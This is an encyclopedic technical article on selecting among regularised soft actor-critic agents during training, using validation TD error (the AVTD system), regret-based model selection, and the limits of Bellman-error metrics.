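# Online selection among regularisers in reinforcement learning, and its regret guarantees

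## Regularisation in deep reinforcement learning and the choice to be made

Online selection among regularisers is a way of training reinforcement learning agents. Several agents learn the same task, each with a different constraint on its neural networks, and a separate algorithm decides during training which of them acts. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, and the networks tend to fit their limited data too closely. Regularisers are constraints and penalties that counter this tendency by limiting what a network can fit, but no single regulariser is best on every task.

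Engineers have built systems that train several regularised agents side by side and choose among them using a running estimate of each agent's performance. Most of this work has no proofs. Theorists have studied selection among learning algorithms more generally and proved bounds on how much reward a selection rule can lose. These proofs may not apply to the engineers' systems, because the two lines of work differ in what they measure and how they share data.

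### How an off-policy agent learns

A policy is a rule that maps each state of the environment to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually discounted so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, for some γ just below 1. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with an accurate Q-function could improve its policy by shifting towards the actions with the highest values, so much of the difficulty lies in learning Q from data.

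Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, set out the standard example, soft actor-critic (SAC). It has a policy network, the actor, and two Q-networks, the critics. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the policy, with weight α, which keeps the agent exploring. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The actor samples an action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
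2. The agent stores this transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, its store of past experience.
3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions, samples a fresh action a′ at each next state, and computes the target y = r + γ [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)], where π is the current policy.
4. One gradient step moves the critics' predictions Q(s, a) towards y, and another moves the actor towards actions that the critics rate highly.

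The Q-values inside y come from slowly moving copies of the critics, which steadies the target. The target is still bootstrapped, since it contains the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. The squared gap between prediction and target, (Q(s, a) − y)², is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. A small TD error means that the critic's estimates are consistent from one step to the next, but they can still be wrong. If γ is 0.99 and a critic overestimates the value of every state and action by 100, its prediction is 100 too high and its target is 99 too high, so the gap between them is only 1.

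SAC is off-policy, so step 3 works on any stored transition, whichever policy produced it. On-policy algorithms discard their data after each change of policy. According to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), keeping the data often improves sample efficiency by an order of magnitude. Sample efficiency matters most on hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 environment steps, or about two hours of training. Too many falls would eventually have damaged the robot.

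### Why many updates per step should help and often hurt

The update-to-data ratio (UTD) is the number of gradient updates that an agent makes per environment step. Standard algorithms such as SAC keep it at 1, while recent methods raise it to about 20, according to *R2R2* (2026). Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* that an agent should learn as much as it can from the buffer before it collects more data, because a transition takes robot or simulator time and an extra gradient step takes only computation. They also point out that in many environments the extra updates lower performance.

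Two experiments in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) show how badly too many updates on early data can harm an agent. In the first, a SAC agent collected 100 transitions on a simulated running task, was updated 100,000 times on those transitions alone, and then resumed ordinary training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. The second experiment ran SAC at nine updates per step, a ratio used in practice, and the agent performed poorly. When a freshly initialised agent was given the failed agent's replay buffer, its returns rose quickly towards the best possible on the task. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the poor performance came from the earlier updates' effect on the networks.

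Bootstrapping makes the problem worse than ordinary overfitting. If the critic overrates an action that is rare in the buffer, the actor shifts towards it, and the inflated value enters the targets for other states. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect in a toy problem. The unconstrained network had the lowest error when they trained the critic directly on the true values. The ranking reversed when they used bootstrapped targets from replayed data, with the tightest constraint they tried on the weight updates giving the lowest error. A regulariser can therefore make a bootstrapped critic more accurate even if it doesn't help in ordinary regression.

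In large networks, the feedback can make training diverge. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, with hidden layers of 2,048 units and four updates per step. They stopped any run whose critic loss or value estimates exploded, which happened in 17 of 32 plain runs but in none with the same seeds and layer normalisation in the critic. Network size also matters, since networks with two layers of 256 units, trained on smaller batches and over a shorter horizon, did not diverge in any of 24 runs at 16 updates per step. Preventing divergence does not by itself produce a good agent, because training can fail in other ways. In the pairs where neither run diverged, the agent with the normalised critic ended with about a third of the plain agent's return.

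### What the regularisers do to the Q-network

Some regularisers act on the weights. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines weight decay as adding a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, proportional to the squared size of the weight vector θ. This favours small weights and simpler functions. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. This limits how sharply a layer's output can change.

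Dropout and layer normalisation act on the signals inside the network. Dropout sets a random fraction of the units to zero on each training pass, so that the prediction cannot depend on only a few of them. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to zero mean and unit variance, separately for each input, and then applies a learned scale and shift. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) combines the two in DroQ, an agent that has two such Q-networks and makes 20 updates per step.

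Periodic resets are a cruder method, in which the agent re-initialises some or all of its network weights at fixed intervals but keeps the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps. The return drops sharply after each reset, but the agent can recover within a few thousand steps because it still has the buffer, and on some tasks it then exceeds its earlier return.

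Pessimistic value targets lower the values the network is trained to fit, without changing the network itself. The target replaces the estimated value of the next state with μ − βσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the value estimates and β sets the degree of pessimism. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) note in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* that taking the minimum of two critics is the case β = 1. Plain SAC uses this minimum, so it already includes one regulariser.

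### The best choice varies by task

Li and colleagues collected failure cases from two families of simulated control tasks, the MuJoCo tasks in Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. DroQ and resets did well on the Gym tasks and poorly on the DeepMind Control tasks, while weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 did the reverse. Some of this reversal may come from the update schedule, because the agents made 20 critic updates and one actor update per step on Gym, but nine of each on DeepMind Control. A method that fails on certain tasks can also still help across a whole suite. Nikishin and colleagues found that resets raised SAC's interquartile mean score on DeepMind Control from 501 to 656. Still, anyone who had chosen a regulariser using Li and colleagues' tasks from one family would have chosen the wrong one for those from the other. Nauman and colleagues found a similar split for layer normalisation,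 which was strong on DeepMind Control and very poor on the robot-arm tasks of MetaWorld.

More recently, Özalp (2026) varied pessimism and dropout on nine tasks in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*. The algorithm is related to SAC, but its single critic outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the one-step target, which is then penalised by βσ. The scores below are interquartile means over the last 1% of evaluation episodes, from five seeds per setting, with a dropout rate of 0.01 in the actor and critic.

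| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| Swimmer | 104 | 94 | 70 | 54 | 46 |
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| Walker2d | 4,299 | 6,306 | 5,842 | 5,795 | 5,539 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 62 | 119 | 43 | 0 | −60 |
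| BipedalWalker | 172 | 125 | 263 | 308 | 305 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |

With five seeds the small gaps mean little, and Özalp's own list of best settings gives 0.25 for Ant, where this sweep slightly favours 0.125. The large gaps are more informative. A fixed β of 0.125 loses about 60% of the attainable score on Hopper and on BipedalWalker, although it looks like a sensible compromise. With the best value for Hopper, the agent fails on LunarLander, a task on which it can otherwise succeed. The best β can differ even between closely related tasks. BipedalWalker and its Hardcore version use the same two-legged robot on easier and harder terrain, but the best β for the first scores nothing on the second. Özalp attributes the pattern to the value estimates, which are too high on some tasks when β is small and too low on others when it is large, and offers no way to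 set β other than trying values.

The results for dropout were equally mixed. With β at the value chosen for each task, dropout worked best in the actor alone on four tasks, in both networks on three and in the critic alone on one, while one task did best without any dropout. On Hopper, the agent did not converge without dropout in the critic. Özalp describes actor dropout as a consistent improvement, but the best setting on two tasks had no actor dropout. All these runs used one update per step, so the choice of regulariser matters even without a high UTD.

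A sweep like this must train the agent from scratch with every candidate setting to find a good one. Testing five values of β takes five times as many environment steps as a single run, even though off-policy learning is meant to reduce that number. Researchers are therefore interested in choosing the setting within a single run.

### Choosing among learners while they learn

The general problem has M base learners, each a complete learning algorithm. Here, each base learner is an agent with its own regulariser. A selector, also called a master, a meta-learner or a model selection algorithm, decides which base learner acts next. Each decision is a round, and rounds run from 1 to T. In episodic tasks, a round is one episode.

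The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost over all rounds compared with always playing the best policy. If v* is the expected return of the best policy and v_t that of the policy played in round t, the regret after T rounds is the sum of v* − v_t. Suppose the best policy earns 10 per episode:

- Round 1: the selector plays learner A, whose policy earns 4. The loss is 6.
- Round 2: it plays learner B, whose policy earns 7. The loss is 3.
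- Round 3: it plays B again, which has improved and earns 8. The loss is 2, and the regret so far is 11.

A learner's long-run performance depends on how fast its regret grows. A learner that keeps losing 3 per round has a regret of 30,000 after 10,000 rounds. One whose regret after n rounds of play is 3√n has a regret of only 300 by then, or 0.03 per round. Theorists often summarise a learner by its regret coefficient, the number d for which its regret after n rounds is d√n. No fixed d fits the first learner, whose coefficient grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds (*Bayesian Online Model Selection*, 2026).

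Regret can also differ between two runs of the same algorithm. In the Walker2d experiment of Bu and colleagues, runs with identical settings diverged for some seeds but not others, so an average over seeds describes neither kind of run well. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, 2023) therefore distinguish expected regret from realised regret, which is the regret a learner incurs in a particular run.

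The selector's task resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options ("arms") whose average rewards are unknown but fixed. However, as *ORSO* (2024) stresses, the average rewards of base learners change as they learn from more data. Suppose learner A always earns 6, while learner B earns 2 on each of its first 50 plays and 9 on every play after that. A rule that compares averages after 20 plays of each will choose A. If B learns only when it acts, it may never get the other 30 plays it needs to improve. Even after 100 plays, B's average is 5.5, still below A's 6, although B has earned more than A on each of the last 50. The selector therefore has to judge how well each learner will perform with more plays, and its own choices affect how much each learner improves.

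Selectors use different estimates to rank the learners. Rewards measure the goal directly, but they are noisy, and a learner produces them only when it acts. Validation TD error, the TD error on transitions held out from training, is available for every learner at any time, but it measures the critic, and a better critic may not lead to a better policy. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), which gave SAC an unusually small actor, several critic regularisers reduced the underestimation of values but did little to improve performance.

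They also differ in which learners receive the data. In the setting of *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, only the learner that acted learns from the round. Off-policy agents can instead all train on one shared replay buffer, as in AVTD, the selection system of Li and colleagues. Learner B could then improve without acting. However, this requires gradient updates for all M agents at every step, and a learner's progress no longer depends only on its own number of plays, which is the variable theorists use to express its regret.

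## The experiments behind held-out TD error as a selection criterion

Li and colleagues arrived at validation TD error by studying why SAC performs worse when it makes more updates per step. Other researchers had suggested that an agent with a worse policy may collect worse data, that the contents of its buffer shift as its policy changes, and that its critic may overestimate the value of actions missing from the buffer. Li and colleagues tested the first two explanations by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the failure remained, and the third by measuring the overestimation directly. Their most detailed results are for fish-swim, a DeepMind Control task in which a simulated fish swims to a target, because extra updates reduced performance most on that task.

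### Removing the suspected causes

The experiments began by training SAC agents online on fish-swim at update-to-data ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. Returns fell as the ratio rose. The only change to the critics was normalising the last hidden layer, which kept training stable in later experiments on logged data.

To rule out poor data collection as the cause of the lower returns, Li and colleagues reused the log of a SAC agent that had performed well with nine updates per step and periodic resets. They gave each new agent the logged transitions in their original order, a few at a time, as if it were collecting them itself. Agents at all four update-to-data ratios therefore trained on the same good data, but those with higher ratios still earned lower returns.

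The log still ran from transitions collected by a poor policy to those collected by a better one, so Li and colleagues shuffled it before replaying it. The buffer grew as before, but its mix of transitions stayed the same throughout training. The failure persisted, so a drifting data distribution cannot be the whole explanation either. However, shuffling did not remove every kind of drift, because the bootstrapped targets kept changing.

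Li and colleagues tested the remaining explanation, overrated actions, with the Q-gap, ΔQ, which is the critic's average value for the policy's actions minus its average value for the logged actions in the same states. If the critic rates the logged action at 50 and the policy's choice at 80, that state contributes 30. A large gap can mean that the policy has improved on the data, or that the critic has inflated the value of actions absent from the data. If inflation caused the failure, the gap should widen as the ratio rises and the return falls. On fish-swim, the gap stayed about the same while the return dropped. On some other tasks the gap tracked the return, and Li and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar actions contribute to the problem but don't fully explain it.

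Validation TD error followed the failure more closely. On fish-swim, agents with higher ratios had lower TD error on their training transitions (except at a ratio of 20), higher TD error on held-out transitions, and lower returns. In supervised learning, lower training error with higher held-out error usually indicates overfitting.

### How well each metric picks an agent

Li and colleagues then compared four metrics as selection rules: the Q-gap, the two TD errors and the Monte Carlo bias, which is the difference between the critic's predictions and the returns its policy earned. Every 5,000 steps of training on the shuffled log, they noted which of the four agents each metric favoured and how that agent's return ranked, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Picking at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

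| Metric | Average rank on fish-swim | Average rank on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-gap | 2.278 ± 0.017 | 1.819 ± 0.044 |
| Monte Carlo bias | 2.224 ± 0.033 | 1.697 ± 0.044 |
| Training TD error | 2.436 ± 0.045 | 1.701 ± 0.050 |
| Validation TD error | 1.360 ± 0.062 | 1.605 ± 0.052 |

On fish-swim, validation TD error was far better than the other metrics, which barely beat random picks. Over seven tasks, its lead over training TD error and Monte Carlo bias was less than a tenth of a rank, with standard errors about half that size. Even this small lead probably comes from fish-swim alone. The captions to Li and colleagues' plots name seven tasks, including fish-swim. If these are the seven in the table, the average ranks over the other six are about 1.58 for training TD error, 1.61 for Monte Carlo bias, 1.65 for validation TD error and 1.74 for the Q-gap, so measuring the error on held-out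 data gave no visible advantage on those six.

A metric could also have scored well on this test simply by rising with the number of updates, because on the shuffled log, one update per step gave the best return on all but two tasks.

Li and colleagues list the tasks where the correlation was missing. On finger-turn_hard, the agents at ratios of 1, 3 and 9 had clearly different validation errors on the shuffled log but indistinguishable returns, and the same was true of ratios 1 and 3 on hopper-hop. These cases are harmless for selection because the agents were equally good. Quadruped-run is more troubling because, with the log in its original order, the agent with one update per step had a lower validation error than those with three and nine but a slightly lower return. In later online tests, AVTD, the selection system built on this metric, also settled on an inferior regulariser for acrobot-swingup.

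Comparing regularisers is closer to a selector's actual task, and it avoids the shortcut because the update ratio stays high for every agent. Li and colleagues trained SAC on the same log with dropout, weight decay, spectral normalisation, periodic resets and DroQ. On the shuffled log, the best performers tended to have lower TD error on fish-swim, humanoid-run, humanoid-stand and quadruped-run. With the log in order, there was no clear relation on hopper-hop, hopper-stand or finger-turn_hard, where all the regularisers performed about equally well. The regulariser with the lowest error on logged data also performed best in ordinary online training on hopper-hop, humanoid-run and fish-swim, and was among the best on quadruped-run. This is encouraging, but it covers only four tasks.

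None of this shows that overfitting causes the failure. In their abstract, Li and colleagues call high validation TD error the "main culprit", but in discussing related work they more cautiously treat it as an indicator of failure at high update ratios and state that it cannot directly establish overfitting. They also think the apparent overfitting likely coexists with overrated actions or results from them.

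Nauman and colleagues measured overfitting as the ratio of validation to training TD error, and also measured overestimation and plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. Full resets, which target plasticity, often changed the measures of overestimation and overfitting more than methods designed for those problems did. This is a further reason for caution, because a regulariser that lowers validation TD error may be improving the agent in some other way. In their overall results, only overestimation and loss of plasticity correlated strongly with poor performance, and these correlations varied considerably between tasks.

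### A wrong critic with no error

A selector can use an indicator without knowing what causes the failure, as long as the indicator ranks the agents correctly. TD error can rank them wrongly even when it is measured perfectly. One example is a two-step task with a discount factor of 0.9. The only action in the first state, "go", earns nothing and leads to a junction. At the junction, "walk" earns 1 and "jump" earns 0, and either one ends the episode. Nobody has tried "jump" yet, so the held-out data contain only "go" and "walk" transitions, in equal numbers.

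| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "go" | 9 | 0.8 |
| Value of "walk" | 1 | 1 |
| Value of "jump" | 10 | 0 |
| Action its policy takes at the junction | jump | walk |
| Mean squared TD error on held-out data | 0 | 0.005 |
| Reward its policy earns | 0 | 1 |

Critic A's target for "go" is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which equals its prediction. Its value for "walk" is correct. Its value for "go" is false, but the error doesn't show because the target is computed from the false value of "jump", which no held-out transition tests. Critic B is almost right everywhere, but its small error on "go" is enough for a selector to choose A.

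Online training can correct this mistake. Agent A would jump and receive no reward, and the new transition would have a squared error of 100. A selector working from a fixed dataset never gets that transition. Even online training corrects such mistakes only for actions that the acting agent tries.

The Bellman error is the signed TD error averaged over the possible next states, and the value error is the distance between a critic and the policy's true Q-function. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that if the data are missing even one state-action pair that the policy would reach from the recorded ones, some critic has zero Bellman error on all the data and an arbitrarily large value error.

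The problem remains even with complete data, because value errors in the same direction cancel. The Bellman error at a state equals the value error there minus γ times the expected value error at the next state, so the uniform overestimate in the earlier example produced only a small gap. Fujimoto and colleagues show that when γ is 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average absolute value error between about 0.5 and 100.

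Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They trained critics to evaluate a fixed expert policy on five simulated control tasks and measured both errors on a separate test set. One training method, Bellman residual minimisation, reduces the TD error by adjusting both the prediction and the target. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, moves only the prediction towards a temporarily frozen target, much as SAC does. On Humanoid, with data from a slightly noisy version of the expert, residual minimisation had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53 and a value error of 69% of the average true value, while fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 138 and a value error of 3%. Fitted Q-evaluation gave more accurate values on every dataset from a noisy policy, despite its much larger Bellman errors.

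Unlike these critics, Li and colleagues' agents all use the same training method, with different regularisers. This helps, because Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error among critics trained by one algorithm, provided that the data came from the policy under evaluation. But a replay buffer holds data from many policies. Regularisers may also bias values in different directions, as pessimistic targets do by design, and the Bellman error doesn't reveal a bias shared by a value and its target. Freezing the target doesn't help either, as the loss of fitted Q-evaluation tracked value error no more closely than the Bellman error did.

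### Replies from offline model selection

Researchers who choose among value functions using only a fixed dataset face the same difficulty, and some defend the Bellman error. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) prove that a critic with a small Bellman error must be accurate and have a good policy if the data cover every state and action often enough. They attribute the poor results in earlier work to inaccurate estimates of the Bellman error, narrow data, and sets of candidates that all had large errors. In a toy problem where every candidate had a high error, the one with the lowest error earned 0.185, while the best-performing one earned 0.953. Once the set included low-error candidates, those with the lowest errors had nearly optimal policies.

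Inaccurate estimates are a particular problem when the environment is random. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, set out the decomposition:

mean squared TD error = mean squared Bellman error + average variance of the target

The variance is taken over the random reward and next state, for a given state and action. It depends on the critic because the target contains the critic's own values. Suppose that a first step leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 10, or a bad state, which gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step is worth 4.5. The true Q-function has a target of 9 or 0 on that step and is off by 4.5 either way, so its mean squared TD error over both steps is 10.1. Now take a critic that also values the first step at 4.5 but values the two later states at 8 and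 2 instead of 10 and 0. It is off by 2.7 on the first step and by 2 on the second, so its mean squared TD error is 5.6, lower than the true Q-function's even though its values for the later states are wrong.

Regularisation can blur values in this way, so validation TD error may favour overly strong regularisers when the environment is noisy. This matters less for Li and colleagues' experiments than it would on a real robot, because simulated control tasks of this kind usually have deterministic dynamics.

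Zitovsky and colleagues remove the variance by fitting an extra regression model for each candidate. The model predicts the candidate's average target from the state and action, and the selector compares the candidate with that prediction on held-out data. On four Atari games, they scored each method's top five choices from 0% (the worst possible five) to 100% (the best). Their method scored 81% on Breakout and 65% on Seaquest, against 64% and 47% for squared TD error. In all four games, squared TD error still beat importance sampling, which estimates a policy's return by reweighting logged rewards.

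However, the extra regressions take a lot of compute. The Atari experiments took almost a week per dataset on six high-end GPUs, and Zitovsky and colleagues say that their method cannot currently tune actor-critic algorithms such as SAC. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the further objection that choosing the regression model is another model selection problem.

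Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, avoid both the squaring and the regressions. Their selector, LSTD-Tournament, gives candidate Q_i the score

max over k of | average of Q_k(s, a) × (Q_i(s, a) − r − γQ_i(s′, π)) |

where Q_k runs through all the candidates and Q_i(s′, π) is the average value of the policy's actions in the next state. The selector picks the candidate with the lowest score. Because the TD errors keep their signs, random misses cancel out while systematic ones remain. In the example with the good and bad states, the true Q-function scores 0. The blurred critic scores 5, since it undervalues the good state, to which the true Q-function gives a large weight.

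Liu and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 15 candidate Q-functions from versions of the simulator that differed in gravity or noise. Squared TD error and other methods sometimes did better, but they failed badly when the true environment changed, while LSTD-Tournament stayed reliable. Its guarantee assumes that the true Q-function is among the candidates, and it weakens when the data cover the policy's behaviour poorly. Reweighting cannot help in the junction example, because critic A's TD error is zero on every available transition.

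The guarantee also weakens when two candidates are almost proportional. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that this can happen with similar hyperparameter settings, and five agents that differ only in dropout rate could be an example. Their method weights the TD errors by the differences between candidates and subtracts a penalty, and its guarantee still holds for near-duplicates under a separate condition on the data. On Hopper, it was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament.

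These two selectors solve a narrower problem than choosing among regularised agents. They search for the critic that best evaluates one fixed policy, whereas SAC agents with different regularisers each have their own policy.

### TD-overfitting and the size of the network

Later scaling studies examined validation TD error again, this time with larger networks. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that overfitting increased with the update ratio and that smaller batches reduced it on several tasks. They also attributed part of the damage at high ratios to a loss of plasticity, which they countered with lower learning rates. Li and colleagues had also found overfitting, but this study adds loss of plasticity as a second cause of the damage.

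In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied the network's width from 256 to 4,096 units and the batch size from 4 to 4,096, using newer variants of SAC with regularised critics. Larger batches lowered the training TD error at every width. On a task in which a simulated humanoid crawls, larger batches often raised the validation TD error in networks of 256 or 512 units, an effect Fu and colleagues call TD-overfitting, but wide networks tolerated much larger batches.

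The name is slightly misleading, because the effect is not ordinary overfitting. Larger networks usually memorise their training data more easily, but here they had lower error on both training and held-out transitions. Fu and colleagues suggest that a small network cannot keep its predictions for different states separate, so fitting some targets more exactly shifts its values elsewhere, and these values become the next targets. Large batches strengthen the effect by making the updates more precise.

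One experiment used a passive critic, a second network that learned from the main critic's targets but did not affect them. When the main critic was narrow, the passive critic had a high validation error even when it was much wider than the main critic. When the main critic had 2,048 units, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units fitted its targets well, and their validation error fell during training. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them.

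These results support validation TD error as a warning sign. Fu and colleagues describe it as predictive in the same way as in the 2023 study, although the two papers share two authors, Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine. The batch size that gave the best performance also followed the pattern in the validation error, rising with network width and falling with the update ratio. However, Fu and colleagues measured the critics' accuracy by validation TD error, so their experiments do not refute Fujimoto and colleagues' objection that a critic can have low error and still give wrong values.

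The results also limit how much the 2023 diagnosis can explain. Enlarging the network lowered the validation error, when it should have raised it if the critic's only problem were fitting its data too closely. Li and colleagues used two layers of 256 units and batches of 256, within the range where Fu and colleagues saw the problem. Some of what Li and colleagues attributed to missing regularisation may therefore have come from critics that were too small to produce good targets.

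## AVTD: five regularised agents on one replay buffer

AVTD stands for automatic model selection using validation TD error. Li and colleagues designed it to choose a regulariser within a single training run, relying on the link they had found between low validation TD error and high return. It trains several SAC agents at once, five in their experiments, each with a different regulariser. Training repeats these steps:

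1. With probability 0.9, AVTD selects the agent with the lowest TD error on the held-out transitions. With probability 0.1, it picks one of the five at random.
2. The selected agent takes one action, and the resulting transition goes into a replay buffer that all five agents share.
3. Every agent updates its critic and actor from this buffer, whether or not it acted.
4. After every ten episodes, AVTD collects one more episode under the same selection rule and adds it to the held-out set, on which no agent trains.

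If the same agent keeps the lowest error, it takes 92% of the actions and each of the other four takes 2%. The held-out episodes count towards the run's total environment steps, so measuring the error uses about a tenth of the data. Episodes on DeepMind Control last 1,000 steps, so the choice after 300,000 steps is based on about 27 held-out episodes.

The rule in step 1 comes from Li and colleagues' main text and appendix. Their pseudo-code contradicts it by using argmax where the text requires the lowest error and by swapping the two probabilities. A selector built from the pseudo-code would choose an agent at random 90% of the time and otherwise choose the one with the highest error.

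The agents in AVTD share a replay buffer and a held-out set, so they are all scored on the same rewards. Li and colleagues rejected the simpler design of training the agents separately for a while and keeping the one with the lowest validation TD error, because TD error tends to grow with the rewards an agent has found. If an agent has learned nothing and has received only rewards of 0, a critic that predicts 0 everywhere fits its data perfectly. An agent that has started to earn rewards has larger values to predict and will usually make larger errors, so the simpler design would favour the agent that has progressed least.

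### Results on 13 tasks

Li and colleagues tested AVTD on nine DeepMind Control tasks and four Gym tasks, with eight seeds. Of the five agents, one used layer normalisation, one used weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01, one used both, and two used DroQ (layer normalisation with dropout), at dropout rates of 0.01 and 0.03. The researchers compared AVTD with each regulariser on its own and with a version of AVTD that selected agents by Q-gap instead of validation TD error. The table gives each method's average rank by return over the first 300,000 steps, where 1 is best and 7 is worst.

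| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| AVTD | 3.15 ± 0.13 |
| Layer normalisation and weight decay | 3.60 ± 0.14 |
| Layer normalisation | 3.62 ± 0.11 |
| Weight decay | 3.81 ± 0.13 |
| DroQ, dropout 0.01 | 4.23 ± 0.19 |
| DroQ, dropout 0.03 | 4.63 ± 0.14 |
| Selection by Q-gap | 4.96 ± 0.19 |

AVTD leads the best single regulariser by 0.45 of a rank, a little over twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. The selection metric matters, because selection by Q-gap ranked below every fixed regulariser. Q-gap selection did well on some tasks, including Ant and Walker2d, but on Humanoid and humanoid-run it never settled on one of the better agents.

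Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so Li and colleagues also compared normalised returns. They defined an oracle that uses whichever regulariser turned out best on each task, and delayed its learning curve by 10% to account for the held-out data. Weight decay was the best single regulariser on this measure, and AVTD closed 30% of the gap between it and the oracle. On individual tasks, AVTD often matched the best regulariser, and on humanoid-run, the hardest task, it did better than the earlier methods.

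The test favoured AVTD in one respect, because Li and colleagues had already seen how the regularisers performed, and their five included at least one that worked well on each task. An engineer with a new task cannot be sure that any of the candidates will work well, and AVTD cannot make up for a poor set.

### Three checks and one failure

In a test of regularisation strength, Li and colleagues ran AVTD on the four Gym tasks with five DroQ agents whose dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.1. AVTD matched the best of the five rates on each task. When they replaced the selection rule with random choice, all five agents performed worse than AVTD. The paper is inconsistent about whether this control drew a new agent at every step or for each episode. Training five agents on pooled data therefore does not by itself explain AVTD's results on these tasks. Li and colleagues report no such control for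 the main experiment with different kinds of regulariser.

An ablation on fish-swim tested whether AVTD needs held-out data by selecting agents on training TD error instead. This version consistently picked the unregularised agent, which overfitted most, and earned lower returns than AVTD. AVTD consistently picked weight decay, the best choice on that task. The result is clear but covers only the task on which validation TD error had already proved most informative.

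On acrobot-swingup, a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright, AVTD settled on an inferior regulariser. Li and colleagues suggest that another metric might avoid this failure, but they don't explain its cause. AVTD doesn't use returns to choose an agent, so it can't detect such a mistake. It will keep using an agent that gets low returns for as long as that agent's critic has the lowest error.

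### Learning from other agents' data

AVTD relies on agents learning from transitions that other agents collected, and deep reinforcement learning agents are often bad at this. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. One agent in each pair acted, while a passive partner with the same architecture but different initial weights trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agents generally learned much less. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average over 57 games.

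Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to wrong extrapolation. The data contain few examples of the actions that the acting agent avoids, so the network has to extrapolate their values. A passive agent never acts on these estimates, so it never collects the data that would correct them. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agents worse, which is a concern for AVTD because its agents make nine or 20 critic updates per step.

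In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in a system closer to AVTD. They trained ten SAC agents on one buffer and picked one at random to act in each episode. On three of four simulated control tasks, the individual agents did worse than a single SAC agent trained alone on the same amount of data. On Humanoid, the gap was about 3,000 points of return with a buffer of 200,000 transitions. A larger buffer reduced the gap on Humanoid and Walker2d, but not on Ant. In a further test, two agents trained on the same batches, but the one that generated 10% of the data (each unchosen agent in AVTD generates 2%) performed much worse than the other.

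Validation TD error may not reveal the damage. In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a copy of an agent to evaluate the agent's frozen policy. The copy's error on the recorded behaviour was low, but its values for rarely taken actions were wrong, and it performed very badly when acting on them. AVTD's held-out episodes come from the same mixture of agents as its training data, so they also contain few of the actions that an unchosen agent would wrongly prefer.

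Once chosen, an AVTD agent generates its own data and is no longer passive. Ostrovski and colleagues found that having 10–20% of its own data in each batch helped a passive agent considerably, and that an equal mix removed the gap. Suppose an agent takes over after 100,000 steps, having generated 2% of the buffer. If it stays in charge, its share reaches 10% after about 10,000 more steps and half after about 114,000, so the correction begins quickly but is gradual.

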